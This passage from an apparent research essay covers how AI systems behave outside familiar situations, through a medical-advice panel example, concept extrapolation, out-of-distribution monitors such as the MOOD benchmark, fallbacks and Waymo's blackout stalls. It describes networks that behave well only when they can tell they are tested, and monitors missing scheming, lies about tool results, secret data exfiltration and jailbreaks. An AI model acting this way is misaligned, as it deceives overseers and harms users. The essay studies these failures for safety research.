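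The first new treatment is an insulin that patients inject once a week. The panel writes episodes in which the assistant receives the drug's official instructions and the patient can't eat. The advice for daily insulin was to lower the next dose. That doesn't reduce today's danger with weekly insulin, because the last dose is still working and the next may be five days away. The panel reasons that preventing low blood sugar, the purpose of the old advice, now requires frequent blood sugar checks for several days, sugar if the level falls, and a call to the doctor. Suppose that in 31 of 40 episodes the assistant just recommends a smaller injection next time, repeating the familiar advice where it no longer serves its purpose. The developers train it on corrected examples, and it then gives acceptable advice in all of 200 new episodes. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of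 about 1.5%, but the panel considers this good enough for advice that a nurse will check. It widens the assistant's scope to include weekly insulin for adults but not for children, because none of the episodes involved children.

The second new treatment is an implant of laboratory-grown cells that make insulin inside the body. Fewer of the old standards apply to it, because there is no dose to lower or injection to skip. A patient who is unsure about injections can try them and stop, but "try it and see" would be misleading advice about an implant, which may be hard to remove and may require drugs that suppress the immune system. The panel agrees on this quickly because its members already have firm judgements about consent to surgery.

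The panel's members can't agree on whether the assistant should recommend an implant to someone who does well on injections but hates them. Some believe that patients decide which burdens matter, while others believe that nobody should risk serious harm for convenience. Both principles fit every familiar case. The panel therefore accepts the assistant's answers to factual questions about implants, but requires it to pass requests for recommendations to a doctor.

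In both rounds, the panel's reflection established only what would count as good advice, given the medical facts. Those facts, such as how long an insulin lasts and how often implants fail, have to come from clinical trials.

### Whether good episodes are enough

A behaviour missing from the episodes can still be present in the trained network, which gives some output for every possible input. The commenter's claim that such a behaviour is missing from the model is true by definition if "the model" means only its behaviour within the scope. A deceptive network could behave perfectly in every episode the panel writes. If it can distinguish these episodes from real use, real patients are outside its scope, even when the medical details are the same.

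The rule against using a model outside its scope therefore requires the episodes to resemble real use in every respect that could affect the model's behaviour, including whether anyone is watching and what the model could gain. Since developers can't safely stage a real opportunity to seize power, a strict reading of the rule means that no model should ever have one.

The commenter supports the rule by claiming that learning only interpolates. That is too strong if taken literally, since even ordinary test images usually lie outside the convex hull of the training images. A weaker claim is enough to support the rule, namely that training gives little reason to trust what a model does far from its examples.

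Correcting a model's behaviour may also leave its goal in place. *Sticky goals* proposes to test this in the video game Minecraft. Researchers would train an agent to build houses out of diamonds in one part of the game's world, then lock it out of that area and reward it only for collecting diamonds. Finally, they would let the agent do what it likes without rewards. If it went back to building houses, the second round of training would have taught it a new way to pursue its old goal without replacing that goal.

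In the discussion below the proposal, one reader offers to bet ten to one that the old goal won't persist, and predicts that more than 90% of the time the agent would build no houses. According to another comment, such an agent wouldn't be very good at planning. This makes the prediction less reassuring, because a more capable system could still keep its old goal. Likewise, a corrected insulin assistant may have learned only which answers the panel likes. More episodes about weekly insulin won't reveal this unless the panel sometimes makes mistakes.

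### When a concept comes apart

The implant left the panel with a concept, the dose, that no longer applied to anything. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases like this, where the concepts used to define a goal break down. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new situation. In the podcast interview *18 – Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he describes splintering as a matter of degree. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but physicists had to work out what "energy" meant after relativity.

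In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI learns from pictures of faces in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across the picture and unsmiling people have "sad". As long as the expression and the word always match, the AI has no reason to distinguish between them. If it then gains the ability to change the text, it can write "happy" across a miserable face. A system capable of concept extrapolation would notice that the two features can differ and produce two candidate goals, one based on the expression and the other on the word. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark that tests for this. CoinRun posed the same problem with the coin and the right-hand end of the level.

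The number of candidates depends on more than the labelled examples. In another test, each picture shows two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use the upper left curve of the top zero, or any of hundreds of other pieces, and get every answer right. If new, unlabelled pictures show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, and if they show digits assembled from mismatched left and right halves, it is between left and right. New situations can therefore show which features no longer occur together before anyone knows the right answers. This is a reason to generate the reflection test's unfamiliar episodes before arguing about standards.

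Armstrong also has a general way to describe a break. A model of the world is a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. For a gas, the features might be pressure, temperature and volume, and the ideal gas law describes how they are related. A later model describes the gas as atoms bouncing around instead. Suppose a translation $t$ turns each state of the atoms into values of the old features. The new model then implies its own distribution over those features, which we can compare with the old one. The two agree perfectly if

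$$P_{\text{new}}(t(s)\in A)=P_{\text{old}}(A)$$

for every set $A$ of old feature values, where $s$ is a state of the atoms. In that case the new model only adds detail. If they disagree, because the gas contains different types of atom and doesn't quite obey the ideal law, the old model was partly wrong, and the size of the disagreement measures how wrong.

Such a measure might show that a concept is breaking down without showing what should replace it. Armstrong isn't sure the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking. He says it covers both easy and hopeless cases of extrapolation, so whether human values can be extended safely is mainly a question for experiments.

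### One successor or several

A concept may have one sensible successor, several, or none. Energy has one in relativity, more or less. The everyday idea of temperature has two, the physicist's quantity (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and how hot or cold something feels. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successors in physics, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond still holds. Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with abilities and values different from ours, people would have had to choose among several extensions.

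Reflective equilibrium has the same problem. Two panels could start with identical judgements about injections, reason carefully, and reach different but consistent standards for implants. The order in which they consider cases might be enough to cause this. A panel that first compares implants with surgery will think about a single, fully informed decision, while one that first compares them with long-acting drugs will think about monitoring and adjustment. Armstrong mentions a related choice. One could start with people's everyday values and fit them to their preferences about what values to have, or start with those higher-level preferences and fit the everyday values to them. He doesn't know which would work better. Passing a reflection test therefore means meeting the standards that a particular panel reached by reasoning in a particular way.

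A cautious system could try to satisfy several candidates at once. With the faces, it would produce only pictures that show a smile *and* carry the word "happy". Where the candidates compete for resources, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of their scores instead of the scores themselves. Suppose a system gives one candidate a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and a share $x$ of its resources goes to the first. The ordinary weighted sum, $0.6x+0.4(1-x)$, is largest at $x=1$, which leaves the second candidate with nothing. With logarithms the sum is

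$$0.6\log x+0.4\log(1-x)$$

which is largest at $x=0.6$. The logarithm falls without limit as a share approaches zero, so the system never completely sacrifices either candidate. Armstrong's informal version is that nobody knows how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most people's answers lead neither to a world without art nor to one without people.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that some candidate goals can't be satisfied together. For example, he wants a high bank balance, but all the evidence also fits the goal of having a high balance until Bitcoin's public ledger reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. After that point, satisfying one goal frustrates the other. Armstrong replies that this is another case of grue, and that a system should ignore an unexplained reversal unless something in a person's behaviour points to it. He also says that conservative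 mixing is only a placeholder for a better method.

Ignoring unexplained reversals doesn't help the panel, because its two principles about implants are both simple and they conflict over a single patient. A conservative assistant could only avoid recommending anything, as the panel had already decided to do.

Armstrong argues, more optimistically, that good candidate goals should be easy to find. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its training is to produce more such videos, so it might fill the universe with them. But an AI that understands the world well would also see that the videos show real people who are sometimes happy, and the goal of making real people happy fits the data much better than any goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If developers could rule out the goal about videos, the next candidate might be roughly what they want.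 Armstrong strongly believes this but says he hasn't proved it. Even if he is right, someone still has to choose between the candidates.

### Judges who also leave familiar ground

The members of the panel have never seen the new situation either. Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and philosophy, raises this problem in a comment on *Adversarial Examples*, a forum essay about inputs altered to fool a classifier. Developers can make a classifier more robust by training it on such inputs, but they need the right answer for each one. If the question is how good a strange future would be, those answers have to come from people. Asking people about enough situations would be slow, and Dai worries that human values may have adversarial examples too.

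There is some evidence that relatively small alterations to an image can change what people see. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small alterations, then searched for larger ones that changed the classifiers' answers. These alterations also changed what people saw, although they measured at most 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs differ by about 130. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. But the participants saw each picture for at most 0.8 seconds, so the experiment is weak evidence about judgements that people make with time to think.

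Human values could be less robust than this comparison suggests. People may judge sensibly only in a small, poorly defined range of situations. Cults and conspiracy theories would then be cases in which some people found weak points in other people's judgement, and a much better persuader could presumably find more.

The usual reply is that people can check their quick impressions. They can put a problem into words, notice when an argument conflicts with an intuition, run experiments and correct one another. People have reasoned successfully about cities, antibiotics and spaceflight, none of which existed when human brains evolved. An image classifier that fails on slightly altered photographs is failing on cases much closer to its training data than cities or spaceflight are to the conditions in which human brains evolved.

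This reply is strongest for questions of fact. If the panel is wrong about how long weekly insulin acts, blood tests will reveal the mistake. No comparable experiment shows which standard for recommending implants is correct, though it would help to know how many patients later regret having one. People also need to make different mistakes if they are to correct each other. In 1980, the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out that people can accept a bad rule even after reflection. Someone who thinks that a coin is due for tails after five heads may find that this rule agrees with all their judgements about coins. If everyone on the panel reasons this way, discussion will only make them more confident.

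An AI system that writes persuasive arguments could make a weakness shared by the panel much more dangerous, because it can search for arguments that convince every member. The panel can partly protect itself by taking its time, seeking outside criticism, and reaching its verdict before it hears from the model. Dai thinks a real remedy would require solving *metaphilosophy*, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning succeed. People could then use the solution to correct existing errors in human values and extend those values correctly to new situations. Nobody has such a solution, so for now a reflection test can be no more reliable than the judgement of the people who run it.

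### Small errors over many rounds

The procedure moves in small steps because people judge slightly unfamiliar cases better than very unfamiliar ones. But each round starts from the standards the previous one accepted, so mistakes can build up. If each round independently has a 98% chance of extending the standards correctly, the chance that thirty rounds all do so is about 55%.

Smaller steps reduce the total risk of error only if the risk per step falls faster than the size of the step. Suppose one large leap carries a 10% risk of a serious mistake, and a panel divides it into ten equal steps. If the risk is proportional to the size of the step, each step carries a 1% risk and the total is still nearly 10%. If it is proportional to the square of the size, each step carries a 0.1% risk and the total is about 1%. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for human judgement. The second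 may be realistic when each new case has close neighbours that the panel understands, as weekly insulin did. Where a concept suddenly stops applying, as "dose" did with the implant, it may be impossible to divide the leap into smaller steps.

A panel could also retest every new version of its standards on the original cases. This would reveal whether a principle had changed so much that it now led to bad advice about daily injections. But it wouldn't distinguish between two principles that, like the sine and the polynomial, agree on all the original cases and differ only further out.

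Drift is also hard to define. Armstrong's example is the claim in the American Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal, which people gradually extended until it supported votes for women. This went well beyond the declaration's wording and original intent, yet Armstrong counts it as a successful extrapolation, and few people today would disagree. A conclusion that the original judges would reject may therefore still be sound, but the final judges' approval doesn't prove that it is, because a series of bad steps could also have produced people who approve of the result. The best available check is probably to examine the reasons given at each step, which requires a record of them and reviewers who didn't take part.

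### When the model does the reflecting

So far people have done the reflecting, but a capable model may also reflect on its own goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* argues that such reasoning could itself change the contexts in which a system's training is tested. A model that has always helped people out of habit would be in a new situation once it started asking why, even if nothing around it had changed. Training or safeguards might delay this kind of reasoning until competent, aligned systems can help find a more lasting solution, but the essay doesn't assume they will.

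One argument for expecting trouble is that a system that learns to complete long tasks may also come to reconsider why it follows instructions. Long tasks require it to learn when to *step back*, meaning to drop an approach that isn't working and return to the larger aim. This skill will probably generalise widely, because it is useful both for abandoning a failed proof and for finding a light switch in the dark. Ideally, a system steps back whenever doing so would change its plan. By this standard, a system that follows instructions but would stop if it thought hard about its reasons ought to step back and think about them. If its values are a loose collection of learned habits that sometimes conflict, resolving the conflicts could change its behaviour drastically. People who try to make their moral intuitions consistent sometimes reach conclusions they would have found absurd at the start.

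Each step of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them. If there are four steps, and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 41%. People are also a partial counterexample, because many reflect well enough to do skilled work for decades but rarely re-examine their basic priorities. It isn't clear whether this would also be true of more intelligent systems.

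Developers could try to give a system goals that stay stable under any amount of reflection. This would remove the danger, but a system with fully settled values may resist later attempts to change them, so developers would have to get the values almost exactly right the first time. Goals that are stable only under limited reflection are probably much easier to produce. Developers would then have to keep the system from certain lines of thought, which may be hard to separate from the reasoning that makes it useful.

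Researchers can test parts of this argument on current systems. They could copy an agent partway through a task, make one copy reconsider its plan, and see whether the plan changes. Repeating this at many points would show how well the agent judges when to step back, and whether that skill carries over to other kinds of task. A reflection test could also have the model reason at length about conflicts among its guidelines before the panel judges its behaviour. If the insulin assistant has passed only on quick answers to nurses' questions, its scope does not yet include how it behaves after a week of thinking about the purpose of medicine.

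## Recognising unfamiliar situations and falling back safely

The panel in the insulin example accepted the assistant's advice for adults but not for children, so the system has to detect when a nurse asks about a child. If the patient's age is in the record, one line of ordinary code can check it. Detection is much harder when nobody has written down what would make a situation new. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers can't cover every situation in training because the world keeps changing. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on a tidy worktop might find a vase there and have no evidence about whether breaking it matters. Plaut wants such a system to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, then ask for help or switch to a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour that its developers prepared beforehand.

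### Scores for unfamiliarity

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that the detector flags only a small share of familiar inputs, such as 1%.

Low confidence takes the least computation to use as a score, because a classifier already gives a probability for each answer. Its weakness is that some networks become more confident as inputs get further from their training data. Plaut and his co-workers gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The probability of the chosen answer helped to predict whether it was correct, especially in more capable models. But in models fine-tuned for chat, the probabilities didn't match how often the answers were correct, so answers given a probability of 90% may be right much less often. The scores can still rank answers by reliability, but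 choosing a sensible threshold requires data with known answers.

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

To detect unfamiliar conversations, developers train a model to predict familiar ones, then flag new conversations with high perplexity. If the model gives every token in a conversation a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

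A third score uses the model's internal activity. Let $z$ be the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer for some input, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of these lists over the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the mean of the data, in units of the data's usual variation in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A point 10 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. A point 10 units away along the second has a distance of 10, which should almost never happen in familiar data.

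The last common method is to train several models from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. It fails when the models make the same mistake, as the ReLU networks of Rocha and colleagues did.

### Seven kinds of failure the monitor had never seen

Testing such detectors on commercial language models is difficult because the models' safety training already covers most known failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on restricted data. The main training set of their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and leaves out seven kinds of failure that appear only in the tests. They used a language model to check samples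 of the training data for these failures, and it reported few matches, most of them mistaken. The pretraining data may still contain some of these failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which conduct is acceptable mainly in post-training.

In four of the seven test sets, the prompts are unlike those in training. The first contains *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. In the second, the assistant claims that a software tool worked when it failed or didn't exist. In the third, it uses tools secretly, for example to send a user's data to an outsider. In the fourth, it answers requests for code with insecure code. The other three sets have ordinary prompts but unusual answers. In one, the assistant recognises that it is in a test and schemes towards some long-term harm. In another, it flatters the user's beliefs to an extreme degree,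 and in the last, it tries to control what the user does.

The basic monitor is a safety classifier, a language model fine-tuned to estimate whether a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues added a detector's score to the classifier's, giving the detector as much weight as they could without catching fewer of the *familiar* unsafe conversations. They set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations that monitors built on a 9-billion-parameter model caught.

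| Test set | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
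| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

On average, the detectors raise the reported share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row, which the classifier already handled well. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the share rises from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both detectors. This gain is about as large as the reported one, or slightly larger, but the monitors still miss about three in five of the failures they were built to catch.

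Perplexity helped most where much of the answer was unusual, as with flattery. It is poor at finding a short anomaly in a long text because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of about 37%, for a perplexity of 2.7. If half the tokens fall to 14%, the perplexity rises to 4.5. If five tokens instead fall to one in 3,000, it rises only to 3.2, even though those five might be where the assistant lies about an error message. An ensemble of five classifiers averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single classifier, because its members gave nearly the same scores.

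Larger classifiers caught more failures, but in another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with the best combination of detectors did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter classifier with no detector. Broader training data also helped, but only for some kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh. When the seventh was scheming or secret tool use, these classifiers did much better than those trained on a single kind. For most of the other kinds, the broader training made little difference.

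### A million conversations

Most conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a company handles a million conversations and 100 of them contain a failure. A monitor that flags 1% of the other 999,900 raises about 10,000 false alarms. If it catches 45 of the 100 failures, only about one alarm in 220 is real. Reviewing every alarm for two minutes would take about 335 hours. The classifier alone would have caught 39 failures with the same number of false alarms.

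The true number of false alarms would probably be higher, because the 1% rate applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, and the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. If 1% of the company's harmless conversations were unfamiliar in this way, false alarms would roughly double. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili conversations to 7.6%, and the average share of failures caught stayed at 44.8%. This fix is easy, but somebody first has to find the new kind of conversation and confirm that it is harmless. The fix may also make the detector less sensitive to *harmful* Swahili conversations, which the benchmark doesn't include.

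### Limits that better detectors won't remove

Training a model on familiar data and flagging inputs it assigns low probability density can fail to detect unfamiliar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher probability density to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they had been trained on.

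A normal distribution in many dimensions shows how an unfamiliar image can have a higher density than a typical one. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 numbers is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The logarithm of the density at $x$ is then a constant minus $|x|^2/2$. For a typical draw $|x|^2$ is about 3,072, while for an image of all zeros it is 0. The blank image therefore has $e^{1536}$ times the density of a typical one, but nothing like it will ever appear in a sample. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average brightness as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they lie closer to the middle of the distribution, where the density is highest.

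*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Whether a detector should flag an input in the overlap depends on how often that kind of input occurs in each set of data, and the learner has seen only the familiar data. Even without overlap, no algorithm works for every possible kind of unfamiliar data if the detectors it can choose from are too limited. Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, but these restrict the data or require a family of detectors suited to the data. A developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar data will be can't easily check such conditions.

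Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the usual scores don't measure whether an input came from the training distribution. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns whatever features distinguish the two. If a picture of an aeroplane has strong dog-like values of those features, the classifier will confidently label it a dog, and its internal activity may look normal too. A photograph of an animal that looks half like a cat and half like a dog produces low confidence, even though it is the kind of picture the classifier was trained on. Confidence measures how hard it is to choose between cat and dog, and distance between features measures whether those features are unusual. According to Li and colleagues, larger models and more data don't solve this problem.

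### Familiar inputs in unfamiliar situations

A commenter in the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposes that robots shut down whenever the input leaves the training distribution. The detector would be an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each input into a short code and then rebuilds it, well for familiar inputs and badly for unfamiliar ones. In the commenter's example, a factory robot chases a dropped part and opens the emergency exit. The autoencoder can't rebuild the daylight and buildings outside, so a simpler controller takes over and stops the robot.

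Another commenter replies with the example of a new factory machine that contains its own AI system. The robot has never worked beside another AI, so its goals may misgeneralise, but the machine could look and move enough like the old ones for the autoencoder to reconstruct it almost perfectly. The autoencoder's code might also represent something other than what people expect, so that the robot treats the new machine as ordinary equipment. MOOD reports a similar problem, in which the internal activity for several kinds of failure was close to that for familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network may drop distinctions that were irrelevant to its training.

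The first commenter then proposes a second test, in which the robot keeps predicting its next sensor readings and stops if the errors add up to much more than they did in simulation. This could detect a machine that looks familiar but behaves differently. It wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the coin moved but the physics of the game stayed the same.

Plaut and his colleagues tried several detectors on CoinRun, where an agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Ensemble disagreement and a standard outlier detector did no better than asking for help at random. Asking when the agent had low confidence in its next action worked better. So did asking with a fixed probability at every step, which involves no detection. An agent that misses the coin and runs to the wall stays in the level longer, so this rule calls the mentor more often when something has gone wrong. Plaut points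 out that the rule works only because running to the wall does no harm, since help would come too late if pursuing the wrong goal did damage at once.

### Guarantees for systems that may decline

Some guarantees are possible only if a model can decline to answer, which is called *abstention*. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one. The learner gets labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen in any way. It finds a classifier $h$ that fits the training data. Then it searches for other classifiers that agree with $h$ on the training data but disagree with it on many of the test inputs, and it abstains on those inputs.

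Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on a single stretch of the number line and "no" elsewhere. The training inputs run from 0 to 10, and the answers change from "no" to "yes" at 4. One classifier that fits this data outputs "yes" for everything above 4, and another outputs "yes" only between 4 and 12. If many test inputs lie near 20, the two classify them differently and the learner abstains.

With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The same bound applies to the share of new familiar inputs on which it abstains. If $d$ is 10 and $n$ is 100,000, the bound is about 1%.

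The result assumes nothing about how the test inputs relate to the training data, but it does assume that some classifier in the family is always right. For large neural networks, $d$ is so large that the bound is useless. The learner may also abstain on every input far from its training data, which is safe but little help to someone who needs an answer. The guarantee limits only the share of wrong answers, so one of them could still be disastrous.

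### Asking for help when errors are permanent

Learning algorithms with guarantees usually try every kind of action, which assumes that the learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut gives a two-action problem in which this assumption fails. One action leads to a high reward forever and the other to none forever. An agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot find out which is which without risking the permanent loss of all reward.

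Plaut and his co-authors give the agent a mentor who shows it what to do when it asks. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in states unlike any it has met. They prove that over a run of $T$ steps, both the number of requests and the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor grow more slowly than $T$. If the requests grew like $\sqrt T$, for instance, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

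This requires what Plaut calls local generalisation, meaning that knowledge from one state carries over to similar states and becomes less reliable as the states differ more. The agent must also be able to measure that similarity perfectly, which he accepts is unrealistic. Much of the practical difficulty is here, because the detectors that failed on CoinRun were meant to measure this similarity. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it has little value in situations the mentor doesn't understand either.

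Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that has no mentor to ask, but can either follow its trained policy or switch to a fallback that always earns zero. They assume that the policy has a positive expected reward in a completely familiar state, and that this reward changes by only a limited amount per unit of distance from that state. If the expected reward is 1 in the familiar state and changes by at most 2 per unit, it can't fall below zero within half a unit, or below -2 at a distance of 1.5. The agent therefore explores near the familiar state, stops using its policy wherever the results are bad, and always uses the fallback far away. The paper proves that the agent's average loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks towards zero over time. The proof doesn't cover cases where a small change in the situation turns a good action into a disaster, and it assumes that each state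 is an independent draw from the same distribution.

Plaut's group also tried simply telling agents that they could quit, and listing situations in which they must. The agents were 12 language models working on 144 tasks with software tools, and another model scored the results from 0 to 3. Average safety rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. The instructions also told the agents to think about safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether quitting caused the improvement. Plaut plans a comparison to separate the two effects. He also concedes that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty. He intends his method as part of training, to make agents inclined to ask, rather than as a way to detect those that aren't.

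### Acting, asking and refusing

Frequent requests for confirmation take time, and people who receive many of them start to approve everything. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) therefore trained a small model to check each action an agent proposes. The model allows clearly acceptable actions, refuses harmful ones, and asks the user when whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user wants. Deleting a folder, for example, might be routine for one user and a serious mistake for another.

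If refusal is the most probable response, the model refuses. Otherwise it compares the probabilities $p_E$ of executing and $p_A$ of asking, and lets the action go ahead if

$$\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}\ \ge\ \tau$$

A hospital can set a high threshold $\tau$ so that the system asks more questions and takes fewer unapproved actions, while a low threshold can be used for a personal notebook. Changing $\tau$ never permits an action that has been refused.

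Chen and colleagues trained the model on actions in eight kinds of office software and held back a ninth, an email service. The model chose the right response 91.0% of the time on the familiar services and 85.4% of the time on the email service, where the best general model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 80.8% of the time. The errors were mostly cautious. The model asked an unnecessary question for 16.5% of acceptable email actions, up from 5.1% on familiar services, while the share of actions it allowed without a necessary question rose only from 5.0% to 7.7%. It refused about 93% of harmful actions in both settings.

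This result is encouraging for a modest shift from one kind of office software to another. But the system still failed to refuse about one harmful action in 15, and a threefold rise in needless questions leads users to stop reading them.

### Shutting down when a plan looks wrong

*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a forum essay, proposes checking the agent's plan instead of its input, to catch a system that finds an extreme way to satisfy a badly worded goal. Developers describe what they want in several overlapping ways, give the planner some of the descriptions and keep the rest as a test, much as they would hold back data to test a trained model. If the goal is to have hot coffee on the desk in five minutes, the held-back conditions might be that nobody spends an unusual amount of money and that the number of people in the house stays the same. A sensible plan will meet these conditions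 without aiming at them. If the plan fails the test, the system shuts down and the developers rewrite the goal.

The check's main advantage is that it needs no measure of distance from the training data. But it will miss any side effect that nobody thought to describe, and developers who keep adjusting the goal until a plan passes will gradually make the check part of the goal. A planner that knows about the check can also design its plan to pass. To deal with this, the essay proposes giving the agent the goal of pursuing the task if the task's description is correct and shutting down otherwise. The agent should then treat the description's correctness as something it can discover but not change, and have no more reason to tamper with the check than a patient has to tamper with a medical test that will decide the treatment.

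One commenter doubts that this would work, because a useful agent must prefer some plans to others, say A+ to A. If its preferences are complete and consistent, it can't be indifferent between shutdown and both plans, so at least one plan gives it a reason to influence the test. Patients want true results because they want to be well, and an agent would similarly need to want what people want. The essay's author replies that the agent may well prefer one result and still need the true one. Nobody in the discussion had tried the scheme on a real system.

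### Robotaxis in a power cut

Driverless cars are the most developed example of fallbacks in ordinary use. SAE J3016, the engineering standard for automated driving, uses two concepts that would be useful for other AI systems. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, including roads, weather and time of day. A *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that the car reaches when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip.

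Regulators can also narrow a system's operating domain when it performs badly in part of it. In November 2026, California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so they could easily handle a single one. When a car was uncertain, it waited and sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it could go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Videos described by Fortune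 (2025) show cars stopped in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved round them.

Waymo (2026) gives a fuller account in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to move the rest. Waymo adds that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour.

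The sudden change at 5 pm is typical of queues. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests a minute. At 95 requests a minute, nearly every request gets a quick reply. At 110, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request waits six minutes. Companies plan such teams on the assumption that cars will need help at different times and for different reasons. The power cut left hundreds of them needing help at once, more than the team could give. Any plan for AI systems to ask people for help has this weakness if many copies of one system meet the same unfamiliar event.

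The city's account matches Waymo's on some points and is much less favourable to the company on others. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that people had to move, which fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of 1,593 stops. SFCTA also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. It probably confused stops with cars. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand and declines to speculate about other effects on the emergency services. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency work, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's representative had already told the regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (*Waymo stays mum on stalled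 robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, Axios, 2026).

*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) includes a message the mayor sent to Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine. He sent it nearly six hours after the first traffic signals went dark and about nine minutes before the service stopped. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut so that its cars send requests less often. The alarm detects unfamiliar situations across the whole fleet. This event was obvious at that level but looked almost normal at each junction.

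### When stopping is itself unsafe

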